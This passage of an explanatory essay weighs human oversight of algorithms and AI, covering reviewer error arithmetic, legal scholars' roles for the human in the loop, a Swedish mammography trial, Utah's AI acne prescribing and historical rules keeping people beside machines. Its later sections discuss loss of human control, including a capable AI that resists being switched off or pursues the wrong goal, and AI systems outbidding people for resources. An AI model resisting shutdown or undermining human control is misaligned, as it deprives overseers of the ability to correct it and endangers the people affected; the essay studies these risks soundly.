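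Human oversight also shifts blame for a system's errors onto the people overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives had become a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they took the blame and so shielded the people who had bought and sold the system.

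Some of the evidence favours human reviewers. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who caught many of an algorithm's errors. In Michigan, a state system accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations it made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. An error rate of 44% is still terrible, but the reviewers seem to have spared many innocent people, unless they got easier cases.

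### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose an algorithm is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors but overrules a share *w* of the correct decisions. Review reduces total errors only if the errors caught, *e* × *c*, exceed the errors introduced, (1 − *e*) × *w*. The table applies this condition to a reviewer who catches half of the algorithm's errors.

| Algorithm's error rate | Share of correct decisions the reviewer can overrule before doing more harm than good |
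|---|---|
| 30% | 21% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

Even a careless reviewer improves the decisions of a bad algorithm, but a reviewer improves those of a very good one only by leaving almost all of its correct decisions alone. This may explain why Michigan's reviewers were useful while people in many experiments made good advice worse. A rule requiring human review can therefore be right when lawmakers pass it and harmful ten years later, if the algorithm has improved and the reviewers have not.

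The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Wrongly accusing someone of fraud may be much worse than missing a small fraud. In that case, a reviewer who can only cancel accusations may be worth having even if total errors rise.

### Oversight by institutions

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before they use it. He doesn't want algorithms to make decisions without a human.

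In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much the decision needs individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little judgment and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, the agency should leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

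The agency also has to show that its plan for human oversight works. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory with members of the public, then with the officials who would use it, and monitoring it after launch. The tests could compare different arrangements, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice, which seems to help them do better.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

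The proposal moves responsibility to the people who choose the system, who have more power over it than a caseworker does. Its weakness is that a council with dozens of technical reports to read may give them as little scrutiny as a tired clerk gives loan applications. But an institution makes one decision about a system and has time to consult experts, while a caseworker may have to judge hundreds of its outputs. Testing the oversight first is the most useful part of the plan, and a government could combine it with a right to a human decision.

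### The MABA-MABA trap

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that policymakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap", a term taken from critics' name for the Fitts list. Policymakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something people are good at, such as judging unusual cases, so they add a person and expect the strengths of both. But a person and a machine together form a new system with its own ways of failing, and it may combine human slowness with the machine's inflexibility.

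One example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain distrusted a new navigation system that kept going wrong, so he ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this disabled safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the crew realising. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same system.

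Human oversight can also fail because of the institutions a person works within. Many American states require doctors to consult a program that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should not replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who ignores a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so doctors may have little freedom to disagree with it in practice.

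### Nine roles for the human

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers should specify what the human in the loop is there to do. They list nine possible roles, and one person can fill several.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or results that don't suit the individual | Staff who check accusations of fraud |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot whose autopilot malfunctions |
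| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge who explains a sentence |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | An official who hears someone's case |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A doctor who decides whether to follow software's advice |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An official whose approval changes nothing |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader who must approve each automated trade |
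| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a person | A driver in a truck that can drive itself |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser who enters a client's details |

The powers a human in the loop needs depend on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision needs to know how the system reached it but does not necessarily need the power to change it, and someone who is only there to take the blame needs no power.

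Naming the human's role also makes it harder to present a rule that protects jobs as one that protects the public. If the worry is about errors, a lawmaker could require a more accurate algorithm instead of a person. Minneapolis nearly required a "safety monitor" in driverless taxis, and the proposal would have been easier to judge if its sponsors had separated protecting jobs from protecting the public.

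The professors found that the oversight rule in the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act mixed purposes. The rule seemed intended to have a human both catch errors and protect dignity, but it relied on methods from product safety law. An engineer can measure how often an overseer catches faulty results, but it is much less clear how to test whether the overseer has protected someone's dignity.

### Railways, reactors and medical devices

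For better models, Crootof and colleagues turn to American rules that deal with people and machines as one system.

The railway rules are the most detailed. Designers of automatic train control have to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give warnings early enough to act on, and explain what the automation has done and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information should go in the centre of the operator's view. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so they can later check them against experience.

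Nuclear regulators demanded better control rooms after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, where an instrument had shown a valve as closed when it was open. The regulations are brief, but the guidelines for reviewing a control room's design run to 563 pages. Medical devices vary more than control rooms do, so the rules for them are more general. Makers of some devices, such as machines that perform chest compressions, must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively.

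The professors call these examples successful, but they describe what the rules require without measuring how many accidents the rules prevented. They also concede that such regulation is expensive, comes from expert agencies and may be excessive where mistakes don't injure anyone. A benefits office is unlikely to get a 563-page manual, but it could copy the cheaper parts, such as testing the system with real caseworkers and recording the assumptions about what they will notice.

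### Reasons to keep the human anyway

Green's evidence is mostly about accuracy, but some arguments for a human decision do not depend on accuracy.

One of these is dignity. European lawyers have argued that letting a machine make an important decision about someone reduces that person to a set of data. On the strongest version of this view, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects this as "neo-Luddite". A more moderate version holds that people should be able to tell their side to someone who can respond to it. This version is easier to defend, and a 1.2-second review obviously fails to meet it. The objections to looms and autopilots had no real equivalent, because those machines did not make decisions about people.

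Accountability is another reason to require a human, as long as the person has the power, information and time to decide. Having someone who can explain a decision may also help people accept it. In a 2021 study, people considered legal decisions less legitimate when AI played a larger part, though the source of the data mattered far more.

Delay can also be useful. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was probably a false alarm, and he was right. A system that responded automatically would not have paused for that judgment. But distrust of a machine also contributed to the *McCain* collision, and delay can harm people who are waiting for benefits or a diagnosis. Delay makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo. California's law applies this principle by requiring a clinician for refusals but not for approvals.

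None of these arguments shows that a human should make the decision however many extra mistakes result. Someone could reasonably prefer a human judge to software that predicted reoffending slightly better, but prefer the software if the judge made twice as many errors.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could replace some of that work by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to the usual two readings or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read every mammogram, and a second read those with the highest scores.

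Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and produced no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%.

Finding more cancers at screening does not prove a benefit, since some of them might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those the screening had missed. These were 12% less common with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Single-pilot airliners have not yet passed a similar test of equivalence, which is much harder to carry out for them because crashes are far rarer than cancers.

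The trial is strong evidence for this way of using AI, though it took place in one country with one company's software. It could not show whether radiologists will gradually lose skill. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland gives some reason to worry. After doctors began using AI, they found growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study was not randomised, so other changes could explain the drop.

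In Sweden, radiologists did less of the reading because a controlled trial supported the change, and a second radiologist still read the riskiest images. After a result like this, a rule requiring two readers for every image would be hard to defend on safety grounds. The trial doesn't show that the remaining radiologist can be removed, because it had no group in which the AI read alone.

The human role could also shrink without any change in the rules. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, as summarised by Crootof and colleagues, expect that once medical AI is good enough, following its advice will become the legal standard of care. A doctor who overruled it and turned out to be wrong could then be liable, which would give doctors a strong reason never to disagree with it, even though they would still be in the loop.

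### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is loosening human oversight of AI prescribing on a schedule. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions that its AI writes without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The AI can choose from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

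In Utah's program for AI acne prescriptions, a physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review them afterwards. After that, they check only a sample. *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, from the local radio station KDXU, describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10%. The physician thus moves from in the loop to on the loop after the first 100 patients.

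As reported, these steps depend on how many patients the company has treated, not on how well those patients did. The numbers are small. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show only that the error rate was probably below 3%, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Those tests help, but they did not involve live patients.

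Spot checks can easily miss rare errors. If the AI wrote 5,000 prescriptions in a month and made a serious mistake in five, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The company must also report harmful side effects to the state within 24 hours, and these reports may reveal more than the sample does. It must also report how often physicians agree with the AI. This figure will be more informative if physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, because automation bias could otherwise raise it.

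This evidence may be enough for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app also costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. But the same evidence would be weak support for letting AI prescribe more dangerous drugs. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards expected of a doctor. His members could lose work to AI, though the company also has revenue at stake.

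Utah exempted one company from its law that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The exemption lasts a year, with a possible extension of two more. Granting or withdrawing such an exemption is easier than passing or repealing a law. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, although after the first 100 patients the clinician may not have seen it before it reaches the pharmacy.

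## What the cases share and how far they bear on AI

Some human roles disappeared within a few years of the introduction of a machine that could fill them, while others lasted for generations. The years in the table below start when a machine first did the job in ordinary use. The figures are rough because choosing that date takes some judgment.

| Role | Main objection to removing the person | What kept the person there | Years from workable machine to removal | Now |
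|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand worker raising the nap on woollen cloth | Livelihood | Statute, poorly enforced | More than 250 | Gone |
| Handloom weaver (British cotton) | Livelihood | Willingness to work for very low pay | Nearly 60 | Gone |
| Lift operator | Safety | Habit, and controls too simple for busy offices | About 50 | Gone almost everywhere |
| Switchboard operator | Capability | Telephone companies' own choice | At least 60 | Gone almost everywhere |
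| Walker in front of a car (Britain) | Safety | Statute | 8 | Gone |
| Fireman on freight diesels (US) | Safety and livelihood | Union contract | 47 | Gone |
| Flight engineer (US) | Safety and livelihood | Regulation, then union contracts | 16 to the 1981 ruling, about 40 to the last flights | Gone |
| Driver on Paris Line 1 | Livelihood | Cost of conversion, and talks with unions | 14 | Gone; drivers moved to other jobs |
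| Second crew member on freight trains (US) | Safety and livelihood | Union contracts, then regulation | Not removed | Required, with exceptions |
| Second airline pilot | Safety | Regulation since 1931 | No such machine in airline use | Required |
| Taxi driver (US) | Safety and livelihood | State and city rules | None in Phoenix, 6 so far in New York State | Depends on the place |
| Person deciding on a loan or benefit (EU) | Accountability | Data protection law | Not removed | Required, with exceptions |

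Eight of the twelve roles have disappeared, after a median delay of between 30 and 50 years. The range is wide mainly because one can date the automatic lift from 1900, when it first worked, or from about 1950, when it could handle a busy office tower.

### Why some rules lasted

Twelve cases are too few to separate the possible causes, especially because some causes tend to occur together. Aviation, for example, has both strong unions and rare but terrible accidents. Comparing similar roles still gives some idea of which causes matter.

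The flight engineer and the "featherbird", the spare pilot in early jets, sat in the same cockpits, and both had powerful unions. Airlines got rid of the featherbird in about six years, but engineers kept flying for decades. Much of the difference is probably because the engineer had a panel to operate, while the featherbird had nothing to do. But a role can last even without real work. Parliament kept requiring a man to walk ahead of steam engines for 18 years after an MP had called him useless on most country roads.

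That man's job survived partly because he cost little relative to the load, as the second person on a freight train does. A monitor in a Minneapolis taxi would have cost about half a typical Waymo fare, so Waymo had much more reason to fight the rule.

The locomotive firemen were expensive but lasted anyway, because they had a contract and could stop the country's freight. The handloom weavers had neither advantage. But organised workers more often gained time and better terms than permanent jobs. A strike can also backfire, as it did for New York's lift operators.

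Accidents that make the news also help protect a human role, whether or not the person in that role would have prevented them. Lac-Mégantic did this for the second person on freight trains. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a similar pattern in technologies that societies have restricted at great expense. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. The public also tends to blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but seldom for refusing something that would have gone well.

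Where accidents are rare, as with airliners, safety also takes a long time to prove. A ban can then last indefinitely, because it prevents anyone from collecting the safety record that would justify lifting it. AI Impacts finds the same problem in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Opponents of experiments object that the technique hasn't been shown to be safe, but showing that would require experiments.

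Foreign competition weakens a rule if the product can be imported. It hastened the end of Britain's rule for cars, and imported yarn hurt Chinese hand spinners while local guilds were keeping the mills out. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, competition from Brazil led unions in the American iron-ore industry to make concessions on work practices. Lifts don't face this pressure because a lift ride can't be imported.

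If these patterns carry over to AI, a requirement for human approval should last longest where approvals are few and a failure would be an obvious catastrophe, as with launching a nuclear weapon. The requirement seems most likely to be dropped where people approve thousands of routine decisions, such as loan applications, because software can quickly build a track record and an unjust refusal attracts little public attention.

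### Political power

Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the 2013 forecast about truck driving, puts more weight on politics. His book *The Technology Trap* (2019) traces how technology has shifted economic and political power. In an interview about the book, Aviva Investors' *The technology trap* (2019), he says that before the Industrial Revolution rulers often blocked machines because craft guilds had strong political influence. Britain's government was the first to side with manufacturers instead of rioters.

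Plenty of evidence shows that rulers blocked machines. An article from the Japanese research institute RIETI reports that many European cities banned automatic looms in the 17th century because they feared unrest. Emperor Francis I of Austria was still stopping new factories in Vienna at the start of the 19th century, according to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a review of Frey's book. The croppers' story also fits, since Parliament repealed the old woollen statutes after the larger manufacturers campaigned against them.

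Why governments changed sides is less clear. Many economic historians credit new ideas about the benefits of technology. In the VoxEU article, the economists Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente credit the growth of markets instead. In a small market, a new machine doesn't pay, so workers have nothing to organise against. In a medium-sized market, it pays, but not enough to cover the cost of overcoming their resistance. In a large market, manufacturers earn enough to defeat the guild or win over the government. Records from 55 Italian cities between the 14th and 19th centuries show roughly this pattern, with guilds less common in both the smallest and the largest cities. Other explanations would also fit, but the pattern suggests that political power depends partly on profits.

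Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested how political resistance affected the spread of 20 technologies in 23 advanced countries over two centuries. They could not observe lobbying directly, so they compared technologies that replaced an older one with technologies that had no predecessor, and so no established industry to lobby against them. The replacements spread more slowly than the others in countries where politicians could easily raise barriers, such as those with military regimes or ineffective courts. This is better evidence than anecdotes, but the lobbyists in their model are producers protecting profits, so the result may not apply to workers protecting jobs.

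If Frey is right, whether limits on AI last depends on whose side governments take. AI companies have a lot of money, but Frey also says that people who lose work to automation are more likely to vote for populist policies, and there could be many more such voters.

### Remembered defeats and forgotten successes

People who argue from history usually start with famous cases, and in most of those the resistance failed. According to VoxEU, the Luddites became the symbol of resistance to machines although they lost within six years, while craft guilds had blocked machines for much of the Middle Ages. Comin and Hobijn mention that scribes in Paris delayed printing there by 20 years.

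The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint has worked, because a technology that somebody considered and abandoned leaves few traces. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or started. For centuries, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Surviving human-presence rules are also easy to overlook, because they come to look like part of the job. Few passengers, for example, think of the copilot as the result of a 1931 rule.

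Suppose someone lists seven rules that kept a person beside a machine, all of which fell, and then remembers three that survived.

| Cases counted | Fallen | Surviving | Share fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous defeats only | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Three survivors added | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| Two more forgotten survivors for each of those three | 7 | 9 | 44% |

Even the 70% is very uncertain. If the ten cases were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 93%.

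The bias may also run the other way, because people forget rules that a legislature quietly repealed, and some surviving rules will fall later. The American rule on train crews is only two years old. In addition, most of Maas's examples are of technologies that nobody built, and not building a technology is different from keeping a person beside a machine that everyone already uses.

It is also unclear how far successful restraint of other technologies is a guide to AI. AI Impacts cautions that the benefits of nuclear power and geoengineering are spread so widely that no single company could capture most of them, which may be why nobody fought harder for these technologies. AI companies expect to capture a good deal of the benefits of AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year. The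 gains therefore come much faster than a power station's, which the commenter expects will make support for strict limits harder to win. Maas himself thinks that AI lacks several features that made past restraint possible, such as a long wait before any profitable use.

Saying that machines replaced the human anyway also ignores how long each rule lasted. Suppose a rule has the same chance of ending every year. If such rules last 50 years on average, that chance is 2%, and a rule in force today has about an 82% chance of surviving the next ten years. If they last five years on average, the yearly chance is 20%, and the chance of surviving ten years is about 11%. Ten years might be enough for a government that wants human approval of some AI decisions while engineers learn how to test the software.

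### How AI differs from earlier machines

A power loom could only weave and an automatic lift could only go up and down, but AI can already do parts of many jobs. The same model may write software and review insurance claims. This generality makes the capability objection a weaker basis for a lasting rule, because developers may next work on whatever AI cannot do today. But it strengthens the safety objection, because while an engineer can test a lift at every floor, nobody can list all the situations that a general system will meet.

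AI is also improving much faster than the power loom did, whose speed doubled only about every 23 years between 1802 and 1860. AI developers now release markedly better models several times a year, but the European Union drafted its rule on human oversight in 2021 and will not apply it before December 2027. A rule based on the mistakes of one generation of models may be out of date before it takes effect. Delaying automation also helps workers less when machines improve quickly, because fewer of them will retire before the change arrives.

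But rapid change makes safety harder to prove. A company that replaces its AI model every few months never has the kind of long safety record for its current model that airlines had by 1981 for jets with two-person crews.

The next difference is that AI may also take the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, reviewed more than two centuries of worry about machines and found that predictions of lasting mass unemployment had mostly been wrong. They quote a union leader who predicted in 1995 that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force would be enough to produce all the goods people needed, which turned out to be far off.

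They think the main reason is that early machines could replace only a limited range of human activities. The machines also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created new industries. A handloom weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Mokyr and colleagues don't dismiss the harm to the weavers themselves.

They thought it "frighteningly plausible" that AI would be different, since machines might soon read, compare and make quick decisions. But they expected most people to keep useful work because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that each worker, country or machine should do the work for which it gives up the least. Even a machine that is better than people at everything cannot have a comparative advantage in everything.

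The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how much people will be paid. Suppose an AI that costs $1 an hour to run can draft 100 contracts or translate 50 letters an hour, while a person can draft one contract or translate two letters. In the time the AI takes to translate a letter, it could draft two contracts, while the person could draft only half of one, so the person should translate. If AIs are scarce, that job may pay decently. But if anyone can start another copy for $1 an hour, a translated letter will cost about 2 cents, and the person will earn 4 cents an hour. The handloom weavers also kept their work for decades after it had stopped providing a decent living.

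Wider job losses would strengthen the objection that automation threatens people's livelihoods and give more people a reason to vote for limits. They would also weaken strikes, which achieve little if the employer no longer needs the strikers.

The last difference is that some limits on AI exist to keep humans in control, and better performance does not meet that aim. If a person must authorise an attack because people should hold that power, a more accurate weapon is no reason to drop the rule. Greater capability may even be a reason to keep it, because a more capable system could do more damage if it pursued the wrong goal. The earlier machines did not pose this risk. A power loom could not resist being switched off, and the fight over who controlled machine tools was between two groups of people, managers and machinists.

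So the defeats of the Luddites and the firemen are poor evidence that people are wrong to want control over AI. People can also want control without wanting a person in every loop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, just as a taxi passenger chooses the destination and leaves the steering to the driver.

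### Whether competition will push people out

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its own societies without any AI seizing power. They say economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, that need disappears. Votes and purchases also lose influence, because people who earn less have less to spend, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to please its citizens.

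This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that gives AI more control, and may go out of business. Companies that grow rich by using AI can spend money to shape laws and public opinion. People also stop training for careers they expect AI to take, which makes them a worse alternative to AI even sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, a "series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

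Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, and growth may hide the change. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

History supports the claim about competition, since small Yorkshire workshops without shearing frames struggled to compete with those that had them. In 1765 the English writer William Mildmay conceded that machines might "destroy the necessity of labour" but recommended them anyway, because other nations would otherwise outcompete Britain. Mokyr and colleagues compare this reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be foolish to hold back even if everyone ends up worse off.

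But a rule that binds every competitor removes much of the competitive pressure. Airlines don't lose business to rivals that fly large jets with one pilot, because no airline is allowed to. Competition therefore threatens voluntary oversight, and rules that foreign companies can avoid, more than it threatens a rule that covers a whole market. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that companies will lobby to change such a rule. American railroads have been trying to overturn the two-person crew rule since 2024, so far without success. But they are not growing richer from one-person crews in the meantime, whereas AI companies would be growing richer from AI.

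*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, also relies on politics. It argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), however, argues that institutions protect people only if the AI's dependence on them, together with what it would lose in a conflict, outweighs the share of resources that people need. If AI systems also enforce the law, that protection depends on those systems' values.

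That answer assumes an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them, so it would not apply if developers learned to build AI that reliably cares. But it does show a weakness in relying on the vote. The firemen's contract protected them because they could stop the trains, and a right that people have no power to enforce may protect them much less.

Two other papers question how much the gradual scenarios establish. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which has been a fair description of AI so far but may not hold in the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI counts as permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their practical influence and any realistic way of regaining it. Whether people could regain their influence is a useful test for any role. A building owner could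 hire lift operators again within weeks, but an agency that has run on software for twenty years may have nobody left who knows how to assess a claim. The paper also warns that people can keep formal authority after losing their influence.

### Whether people will stay as supervisors

In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Nina Panickssery says she thinks people who predict widespread automation underestimate the demand for human experts. Panickssery expects people to stay on to oversee and audit AI systems and set high-level strategy, because humans in the loop will be critical to keeping AI reliable and in line with human aims.

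A commenter replied that oversight and auditing are jobs too, and AI may be better at them. When machines replaced farm workers, people moved into new jobs that machines could not yet do. This time, AI might do the new jobs better than people from the start. Chess is a small precedent. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a program could still beat a program alone, but it is no longer clear that the person adds anything.

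The historical cases partly support Panickssery, since pilots, machinists and metro drivers did become supervisors of machines. But automation can leave very few of these supervising jobs. Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars. If that ratio became normal, there would be only about 2% as many supervisors on duty at any moment as there were drivers.

Supervisors also need something to keep them alert. Airport security partly addresses this by occasionally inserting a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners get practice at spotting weapons, and their employer can measure how many they catch. The same method could work for people who review AI decisions, as long as the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones. It would be harder to use for decisions about strategy, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

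### Whether human error is the greater risk

Keeping people in charge can be dangerous, because people make mistakes. If thousands of lives depended on a game of chess, it would be reckless to let even a grandmaster play without consulting a program. As AI improves, the same may become true of medicine, driving and parts of government. Waymo's safety record is already some evidence of this for driving on ordinary city streets.

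One reply is that people can consult the machine and still decide for themselves. This works only if they have good reasons for disagreeing with it, since a careless reviewer will make worse decisions than a very accurate algorithm would alone.

A better reply is that copies of one program can all make the same mistake, as Waymo's cars did with school buses. AI can therefore make fewer errors on average than people and still carry a greater risk of a single disaster, so comparing averages cannot settle which is safer.

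The chess comparison also leaves out decisions about what to aim for. The rules of chess define winning, and almost everyone agrees that a road crash is bad, but people disagree about how much a city should spend on parks, or how many guilty people a court should let go to avoid convicting one innocent person. AI can work out the consequences of each choice, perhaps much better than any official, but a person who chooses differently from the AI has not necessarily made a mistake.
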